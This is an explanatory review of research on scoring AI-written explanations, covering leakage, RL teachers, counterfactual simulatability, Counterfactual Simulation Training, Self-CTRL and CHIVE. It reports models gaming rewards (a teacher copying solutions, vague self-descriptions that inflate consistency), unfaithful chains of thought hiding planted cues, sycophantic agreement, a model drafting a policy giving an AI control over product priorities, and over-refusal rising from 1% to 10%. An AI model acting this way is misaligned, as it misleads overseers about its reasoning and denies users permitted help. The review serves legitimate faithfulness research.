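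With 600 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, human highlights raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as the researchers corrupted the highlights more. To test for leakage, they highlighted the first tenth of each positive review and the second tenth of each negative one, so anyone who knew the code could tell every label from the highlights. Students trained with these highlights did no better than students trained without any.

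The score depends on how much the student has left to learn. On a question-answering task, a teacher model's explanations added 7.9 points with 250 training examples and 2.9 points with 4,000. With 16,000 examples, the benefit vanished. A low score may mean that the explanations are poor or only that the student had plenty of examples. A list of all the teacher's internal weights could also score well as an explanation, because it would let the student copy the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues ruled this out by allowing only explanations that people can read.

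Results for models may not carry over to people. In one study, thirty crowdworkers read film reviews with either random highlights or real ones from one of two sources, then predicted the model's verdict on 20 new reviews. Those who saw random highlights got 75% right, compared with 68% and 69% for the two groups that saw real highlights. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that the real highlights helped.

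### Help with similar questions

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how much model-written rationales help people. Participants answered a question, read a rationale and answered again. The researchers labelled the rationale "useful" if a wrong answer became right, "not useful" if the second answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both answers were right.

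| Questions and source of rationales | Useful (%) | Not useful (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (OpenBookQA), all three models | 15.3 | 54.9 | 29.9 |
| StrategyQA, all three models | 17.8 | 35.0 | 47.2 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| StrategyQA, T5-Large | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |

Even for GPT-3, only about a fifth of the rationales were useful. This figure understates their value a little, because a rationale can only count as useful if the reader was wrong at first. On StrategyQA, the rationales corrected at least a third of the initial wrong answers. But StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no, so a reader who starts out wrong and changes their answer for any reason will then be right. The "not useful" group also includes both readers whom the rationale misled and readers who stayed wrong.

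A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to whether its rationales helped readers. T5-Large answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than GPT-3's 60%, but wrote the least useful rationales. A rationale could also be useful even if it was false. One that counted as useful dated the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s, to the late 1600s, but still led readers to the right answer, that Al Capone could have read the movement's works.

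Joshi and colleagues found that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, and based an automatic score, GEN-U, on this finding. GPT-3 wrote new versions of each question, and people checked them. Some rephrased the original, some reversed its answer and some needed similar reasoning. For example, the original might ask whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland. The rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres, so the answer is yes. The reversed question asks whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. To answer it correctly, a reader has to use the areas rather than repeat the "yes".

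A small language model answers each new question with and without the original rationale, and the rationale earns

- 1 if the model is right only with the rationale,
- 0 if it is right both times,
- −1 if it is wrong with the rationale.

GEN-U is the most common of these values. On a scale from 0 to 1, its association with usefulness to people was 0.227, compared with 0.035 for the accuracy of the model that wrote the rationale and 0.041 for similarity to a human rationale. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that GEN-U's association is still weak.

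They then trained T5-Large to write rationales with higher GEN-U scores. The share of rationales that people found useful rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that was not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The test set had roughly 460 questions, so the gain in useful rationales is about nine questions and could easily be chance.

### Reinforcement Learning Teachers

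Pruthi and colleagues suggested training a model to write explanations that raise their score. Doing this directly would require training a new student for every candidate explanation or batch of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI found a method that needs less computation. They began by observing that developers often use reasoning models to produce training data for other models. An outcome reward trains such a model to solve problems, which is a different skill from explaining them, and gives no signal on problems the model never solves.

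Their teacher therefore sees both the question and its solution, and only has to write an explanation that connects them. STaR's rationalisation also puts the answer in the prompt, but it keeps any rationale that ends in the right answer. Here the reward depends on a student model, which stays fixed while the teacher trains:

reward = s − λk

The first term, s, measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the question and the explanation. It is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the solution's tokens, plus a small multiple of the lowest log-probability among them. Unlike an outcome reward, s can rank explanations even when none of them is good yet.

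On its own, s would reward leakage, because a student can predict a solution perfectly if the explanation contains it. The second term, k, is meant to prevent this. At each token of the explanation, the program compares the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens with those that the student gives. The teacher's prompt contains the solution, and the student's does not. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

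KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

where P is the teacher's probability for token w and Q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 0.9 to one continuation and 0.1 to another. If the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. If the student gives them 0.05 and 0.95, it is 2.38. A step that only makes sense to someone who already knows the solution is therefore expensive. The penalty k is the average divergence plus a small multiple of the largest one, which keeps the teacher from burying one large leap among many easy steps. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3.

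They trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, using GRPO with 64 explanations per problem. New students then learned from one explanation per problem, for either all the problems or 1,000 of them, and took tests without any explanations. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, on AIME, MATH and GPQA, alongside that of students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning after another model had tidied it up. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters.

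| Student's training data | 7B student, 1,000 problems | 7B student, 17,000 problems | 32B student, 1,000 problems | 32B student, 17,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| The small teacher's explanations | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

The differences are largest with 1,000 problems. With 17,000, part of the lead comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Each of the two students solved just one more of them than the model it was compared with. The small teacher also relied partly on DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained on the same tidied reasoning, and so was the student that computed its rewards.

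Comparing teachers of the same size gives more direct evidence for the reward. Cetin and colleagues trained another 7B teacher with an outcome reward, trained a 7B student on its reasoning, and then gave the student further reinforcement learning. That student scored 38.6%, slightly below the untrained model, or 43.9% if GPT-4.1 mini first rewrote the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on the explanation-trained teacher's unedited text, followed by the same reinforcement learning, scored 50.5%.

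The score also predicted how well students would learn. Before its reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of each problem. The researchers ranked them by score and trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those ranked second, and so on. Across the 16 students, rank and test performance correlated at over 0.89. Training on the top-ranked explanations produced 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had given, so much of the benefit was available without training the teacher on the score.

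Removing k gave the clearest evidence of leakage, because the teacher then learned to copy the solution into its explanation. Students trained on these copies averaged 34.1%, below the 39.2% of a model with no such training. Without the small terms for the lowest probability and the largest divergence, the teacher padded its explanations with repeated checks until they were nearly twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's, and students reached 47.4%.

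The teacher's skill carried over to a puzzle it had not been trained on, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Students trained on its explanations of this puzzle did better than a model trained on the puzzle itself with an outcome reward. However, the method requires a known solution to every problem. Cetin and colleagues also tested only 7B teachers, and left open whether teacher and student could be trained together.

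### Teachers in 2026

*RoDeL* (2026) comes closer to what Pruthi and colleagues proposed. The teacher reads a document and writes several sets of questions and answers about it. A program trains a separate small add-on to the student's weights on each set. The student then answers questions about the document, and the reward for a set is

reward = student's average score − λ × (share of invalid responses in the set)

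The student is now tested after it has learned from the material, so the teacher no longer gains from text that helps only while the student can see it. Answers can still leak if the teacher's sets contain the test questions, though a developer who wants the student to learn facts from a document may want the teacher to supply the answers.

*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) adapts the teacher to the student without measuring what the student gains. The teacher continues from the beginning of the student's own attempt and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. This outcome reward favours a teacher that can bring the student's line of thought to a correct answer over one that explains it well. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* instead rewards the explainer according to how much the rating model improves, and the explainer starts by imitating a stronger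 model.

### What a reader learns from the pens

The scores on this view should treat the pens as follows. D has the same words as A and therefore the same results.

| Score | A and D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain for a reader who cannot price the pens | Full | Full | Full |
| REV | Positive | Possibly positive | About zero |
| Gain if the reader cannot use "8" or "£8" in the explanation | Can multiply 4 by £2 | Can subtract 4 from 12 | None |
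| Student's results on other quantities, explanation hidden | Better | Worse | No change |

LAS would put all of them in the leaking group and give each the same gain. REV and RORA can reject C, which adds nothing once the answer is discounted, but not B, which still leads the reader to 8. Only the test on other quantities reveals the flaw in B, because subtracting 4 gives the right answer only for 12 pens.

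The reward from Cetin and colleagues should penalise B for its subtraction, to which a competent student would assign a low probability. The penalty for C depends on the student. If the student needs to work out the price, it would assign a low probability to "£8" as an opening, and C would lose marks. C would lose almost none with a student that can price the pens without working, because that student would assign "£8" a high probability from the start. The teacher writes every explanation with the answer already in its prompt, as in D's case.

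## Fifth view: an explanation is good if it predicts what the model will do

An explanation like D can teach readers to price pens and still mislead them about the model that wrote it. On the fifth view, an explanation of a model is good if it leads readers to expect certain behaviour and the model then behaves that way. The causes inside a model are usually unknown, but anyone who can run the model can test these expectations by changing its input.

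*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader could not have told from the wording of the chain of thought that position mattered.

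An explanation can be good even if the behaviour it describes isn't sensible. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate description of it would still be a good explanation because it would show where the model refuses too much and too little.

### Questions the model has not yet faced

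*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a score for free-text explanations called counterfactual simulatability. It measures how well an explanation lets a simulator predict the model's output on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the original input. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. LAS and similar scores test the simulator on the original question, so an explanation can help by giving away the answer, but this helps much less when the question has changed.

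The score takes four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes several related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. A simulator works out what the explanation implies the model will answer to each, and sets aside any question for which it implies nothing.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

Precision is the share of these remaining questions on which the model answers as the simulator predicted. If the explanation settles eight questions and the model answers six of them as predicted, precision is 0.75. A second score, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation settles. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

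In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, so a judge might well have passed it.

On yes-or-no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were not much more precise than those they wrote afterwards. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so Chen and colleagues warn that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, they made a model defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

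A faithful explanation can get a lower score if the model and the simulator have different background information. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores. It will answer that pigs can't use chopsticks, which is consistent with its explanation, but the simulator will have predicted the opposite. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation because checking a model's background information for every new question would take too long.

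### Normalised gain

Precision gives credit even for answers that the simulator could have predicted unaided. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compare the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do the same and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

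normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they mislead.

The researchers tested 18 models on questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The changed questions usually came from other records in the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age, which kept the changes realistic. Five language models served as simulators.

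For Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, the simulators predicted 65.73% of answers correctly without its explanations and 69.51% with them. That is 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27, or 11%. Larger models did better:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
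| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Within the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with each increase in model size. Among the proprietary models, it ranged from 27% to 35% with no clear trend. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so no explanation could have brought the gain to 100%. For Qwen 3 32B, the limit is about 78%.

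The gain varied widely by subject. It averaged 43% on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve into the men. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction.

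### Would any explanation help as much?

Any sensible explanation of the same answer might help a simulator, whoever wrote it, so a positive gain does not prove that a model has described its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

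The same figures show that other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the gain comes from information that another capable model can supply from the question and the answer. Some of this information may simply correct the simulators' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. In cases where the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them.

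Normalising doesn't remove the influence of the simulator either. The weakest simulator improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. These gains are 34% and 23% of the possible improvement. A normalised gain of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which simulators produced it.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used predictions of this kind to train models. Most of their experiments involve planted cues, such as a line in the prompt stating that a Stanford professor favours answer B. A model that follows the cue and doesn't mention it is in the same position as D's model with its note. The training has five steps, of which the last four repeat in each round:

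1. **Pair the inputs.** A program adds a cue to a question. The changed input is the same question without the cue.
2. **Run the model on both.** The model reasons and answers each time.
3. **Score the reasoning.** A simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the answer without the cue. The score is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped.
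4. **Rewrite unfaithful reasoning.** If the score is 0, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. **Train on the contrast.** Training makes the reasoning that scored 1 more probable and the reasoning that scored 0 less probable.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss for each question is

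loss = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

where x is the question, r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer from the successful version, and r⁻ and y⁻ are those from the unsuccessful one. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse, so training concentrates on the cases in which reading the reasoning made a difference.

The method rewards the model for admitting an influence on its answer, not for resisting it. In one test question, a woman had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and an added line gave the user's opinion that this was no big deal. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed and didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still agreed.

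Because cues change only a minority of answers, a simulator could be right most of the time by never expecting a change. Hase and Potts therefore combine two rates:

G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, training raised the detection rate from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%, for a G-mean of about 92%. The G-mean rose by 35 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. Describing the test in the prompt also helped, but for a larger Qwen model it added only 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

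Much of this success came from the rewriting. Reinforcement learning on the same score without rewriting took over ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two. On cues absent from training, it levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

### Why the gain was smaller on general questions

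In a second set of experiments, a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking about different entities or replacing "most" with "least". Training improved the simulator's accuracy on these questions by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved just as much when it saw only the model's original answer, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from the reasoning. On MMLU there was no gain.

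A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which one to discuss. General questions pose a similar problem, since a model may not know which of a question's many features it needs to explain. Training on cues also didn't improve results on general questions.

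Training also failed on cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For these cues, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, while for cues in favour of an answer it rose from 34% to 72%. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalize to new questions. The researchers suspect the cause is language models' known difficulty with negation.

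Even the success with planted cues may matter less for newer models. In a summary of their work, Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic stopped using such cues to test faithfulness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its models had begun to ignore them reliably. If a model ignores every cue, there is no influence for its explanations to mention, so these tests can't measure whether its other explanations are faithful.

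### Self-CTRL: change the explanation or change the behaviour

Counterfactual Simulation Training works on the reasoning behind one answer. Self-CTRL, from Pres and colleagues, trains a model's general descriptions of itself, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination. The model writes the description without seeing its response to a particular request, and responds to the request without seeing the description. A consistency function φ then scores how well the two agree.

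If they disagree, training can correct either one. Explanation training changes the description to fit the behaviour, and behaviour training changes the behaviour to fit the description. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

loss = λ × (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) × (explanation loss)

For explanation training, the program samples several descriptions, scores each against one response, and uses the scores as rewards in a method similar to GRPO. For behaviour training, it samples several responses and scores them against one description.

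#### Describing biased coins

The first experiment has an exact measure of agreement. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, the model also learned to state the probability. For the other 50, it saw only sequences of flips. Self-CTRL then used 40 of these and kept ten for testing. If the model produces h heads and t tails for a coin and states that the probability of heads is p, the reward is

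φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] ÷ (h + t)

For a sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails, the model gets a reward of −0.61 for stating that the probability of heads is 0.7, −0.69 for stating 0.5 and −1.19 for stating 0.2. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads in the model's own flips, and it doesn't use the coin's true probability. An extra penalty kept the model from changing its flips to fit its statements.

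The researchers measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for doing no better than stating the average for every coin, and negative for doing worse. On the 40 practice coins, R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten test coins it reached 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 of a model that had learned the true probabilities of all the practice coins. Ten coins are a small test, but the result suggests that what the model learned applies beyond the practice coins.

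#### Describing refusals

In the second experiment, the descriptions were rules about which requests the model refuses. No formula can check whether a response follows a rule in ordinary language, so the experiment used a jury made up of the same Llama model under eight prompts. Four prompts favoured a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and four rejected one. The reward was the jurors' average confidence that the response followed the rule.

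The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test the results in two ways. It predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rule, which gives the normalised gain. It also read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the rule were accurate. The table shows the share of these requests that the model refused, and the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

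| Training | Normalised gain | Refused as predicted (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36 | 15 |
| Explanation only | 0.81 | 92 | Smaller reduction than the others |
| Both | 0.66 | 91 | 3.5 |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62 | 0.5 |

Explanation training made the rules much more informative, and behaviour training made the model safer. Behaviour training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, up from 1% to 10%. A comparison model trained on judgments of its responses, without seeing any rule, did slightly better at refusing as predicted than the behaviour-trained model. Stating the rule may therefore add little when the aim is to improve behaviour.

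### Vague rules and predictable behaviour

A model could raise its consistency by describing itself so vaguely that almost any behaviour fits. This happened in early runs of Self-CTRL, where models often reported the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Pres and colleagues then asked for specific conditions under which the model would refuse. They also chose jurors with conflicting values, who should disagree about what a vague rule requires. But the jurors still judge whether a response complies with a rule, instead of predicting the response from the rule. The researchers consider this the method's biggest limitation, because a rule can permit a response without giving any reason to expect it.

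A specific rule can also be irrelevant to the requests it is supposed to cover. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities. Before explanation training, the model wrote the policy even though doing so conflicted with its stated rule, and the jury's score was 0. After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, but its rule for requests about human control of AI now prohibited hacking credit card systems, describing suicide methods and explaining how to commit physical harm. The policy did none of these things, so the score rose to 1.

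The new rule is more accurate in one sense, since it no longer describes a restraint that the model doesn't show. However, it gives a reader almost no information about how the model treats human control of AI. It may also make the tests easier, because the requests Gemini writes to violate such a rule will be extreme ones that most models refuse anyway. The 400 borderline requests don't depend on the rule, so the gain of 0.81 on them is better evidence. But if the model complies with most of them, a rule that forbids only extreme harms will predict its responses well without describing any finer distinctions.

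The training data can make vague rules hard to detect. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule and a precise one fitted its behaviour equally well. Its consistency score started high and improved, but its explanations became only slightly more useful for prediction. Pres and colleagues conclude that training needs requests just on either side of the boundary between refusal and compliance.

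The other way a model can raise its consistency is to behave more simply. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. To discourage this, the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests that the stated rule doesn't forbid, and continued ordinary instruction training alongside. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a consistency objective needs a second objective, such as accuracy on real data, to rule out trivial solutions.

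Normalised gain offers some protection against simple behaviour, because it measures only the improvement over what a simulator could predict without the explanation. Behaviour training raised Gemini's accuracy without the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. Together with the gains in the table, this implies that its accuracy with the rules rose only from about 71% to 72%. Raw accuracy with the rules therefore improved slightly, while the normalised gain fell from −0.09 to −0.29. But a model could increase a reward based on the gain by behaving in surprising ways and then explaining them. The weight of 5 in Counterfactual Simulation Training creates a mild version of this incentive. Reasoning can correct a simulator's prediction mostly when the model has followed a cue, so a larger weight encourages the model to follow more cues.

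### CHIVE: explanations from experiments

If an explanation names a cause, a program can test it without a simulator by changing that cause. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for explanations of reward models, which score other models' responses. Suppose the explanation is that one response scored higher because it cites sources. The program adds citations to the lower-scoring response and removes them from the higher-scoring one. The explanation has the strongest support if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. *RewardExplainer* then uses the results to make preference pairs for DPO.

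CHIVE, from Karvonen and colleagues, produces tested explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
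4. **Verify.** A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Showing the function without the surrounding script had almost no effect. The agent concluded that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake.

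Karvonen and colleagues take their labels from the experiments rather than from the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each claim is that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, label it false if the change was 15 points or less, and discard anything in between. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, since each was plausible enough for the agent to test.

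The claims can be used to test other explanations. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activations, and none helped it predict which claims were true. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

### Training on predictions and on explanations

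The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own earlier response and a claim about it, and trained the model to say whether the claim was true. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. On new investigations, both models became about as good as Opus 4.8 at judging such claims.

The models also improved on planted cues, which they had not trained on. They had to judge whether they would have answered differently without the cue. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the paper's error rates; guessing would score 50%.

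| Model and type of cue | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, cues on MMLU | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cues on MMLU | 59 | 72 | 80 |

This is broader generalisation than Hase and Potts found, since training on varied real behaviour carried over to a different kind of test. The models don't seem to have relied on introspection, though. After Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but on a different task.

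A yes-or-no prediction is also not an explanation, and anyone who can run the model could test the edit instead of asking for a prediction. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could name a cause the reader hadn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained the same models to write out the agent's findings, including the causes it had identified and the experiments that supported them. Five simulators then predicted which claims were true, with and without these explanations. The explanations helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest.

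This is probably because the trained models learned the form of a tested explanation better than its content. They confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. A strong simulator can already predict well from the original response, so a wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more than it can a weak simulator's. Even a partly correct explanation can help a weak simulator, which predicts badly without one. The planted cues show the same problem. After training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as the cause of 84% of the answers that the opinion had changed, but also of 82% of those it hadn't changed. Before training, both figures were 1%.

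The larger model learned more. Its accuracy at blaming the cue only when it had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus 4.8's 64%. Karvonen and colleagues also suspect that the simulators missed some of what the models had learned, because an explanation may be right without addressing the particular edit in a claim. The mixed result is a serious difficulty for a developer who wants to use the score as a reward, because the same explanation could earn a positive reward with one simulator and a negative reward with another.

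### Telling A from D

In a variant of the pens example, every prompt contains a note giving the price as £8. A's model ignores the note and calculates the price. D's model copies the price from the note, and without a note it treats £2 as the price of a single pen. A simulator reads each explanation and predicts what the model will answer when the note is removed.

| Explanation | Predicted price of 12 pens | Model's answer | Predicted price of 15 pens | Model's answer |
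|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £8 | £8 | £10 | £10 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £11 | £11, if it does subtract 4 |
| C | No prediction | Not scored | No prediction | Not scored |
| D | £8 | £24 | £10 | £30 |

A and D lead to the same predictions, but those predictions are correct only for A. No score based on the other four views could reliably separate the two. B gets full marks if the model does subtract 4, so a developer who also wants correct reasoning needs another score to reject B. C leads to no predictions about other questions, so its normalised gain would be about zero.

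The gain distinguishes A from D only if the simulator, before reading the explanation, assigns some probability to the model having copied the note. If it predicts £8 on the 12-pen question with or without the explanation, both gains are zero, even though the prediction is wrong for D. If it does allow for copying, A earns a positive gain because it moves the prediction toward the model's actual answer, and D earns a negative gain because it moves the prediction away from it.

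The result also depends on which inputs the tester changes. If the question about 15 pens came with a new note giving the price as £10, D's model would copy that price and D would pass. A tester who never removed the note would not find out that the model relied on it.

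## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning was sound?

A flawed positive is a solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning, like B in the pens example. How much flawed positives matter depends on how common they are and whether training on answers makes them rarer. It also depends on whether a model learns less from them than from sound reasoning, which isn't obvious.

### How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

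In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems that ask for a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning in each solution in three rounds, with a different annotator each time. Of the 117 solutions with correct answers, only 58 (49.6%) had sound reasoning.

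| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Sound reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection used for training | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

(The paper's text gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but the totals only add up if it is the sound share.)

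Every step of a solution had to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so one unproved claim was enough to fail it. This probably explains the zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer can be easy to guess and very hard to prove. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the task is to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tries a few simple pairs, finds the right one, checks it for n = 1 and states that it is the only solution.

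Mang and colleagues also classified flawed positives by type. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, and four annotators examined its correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
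| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

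B is a numerical coincidence, and C resembles a miracle step. But someone who divides by x without checking that it isn't 0 has usually worked out the answer. Ignored preconditions like this one and harmless errors make up 49 of the 131 flaws, so a grader that allowed both would report a much lower rate of flaws for the same solutions.

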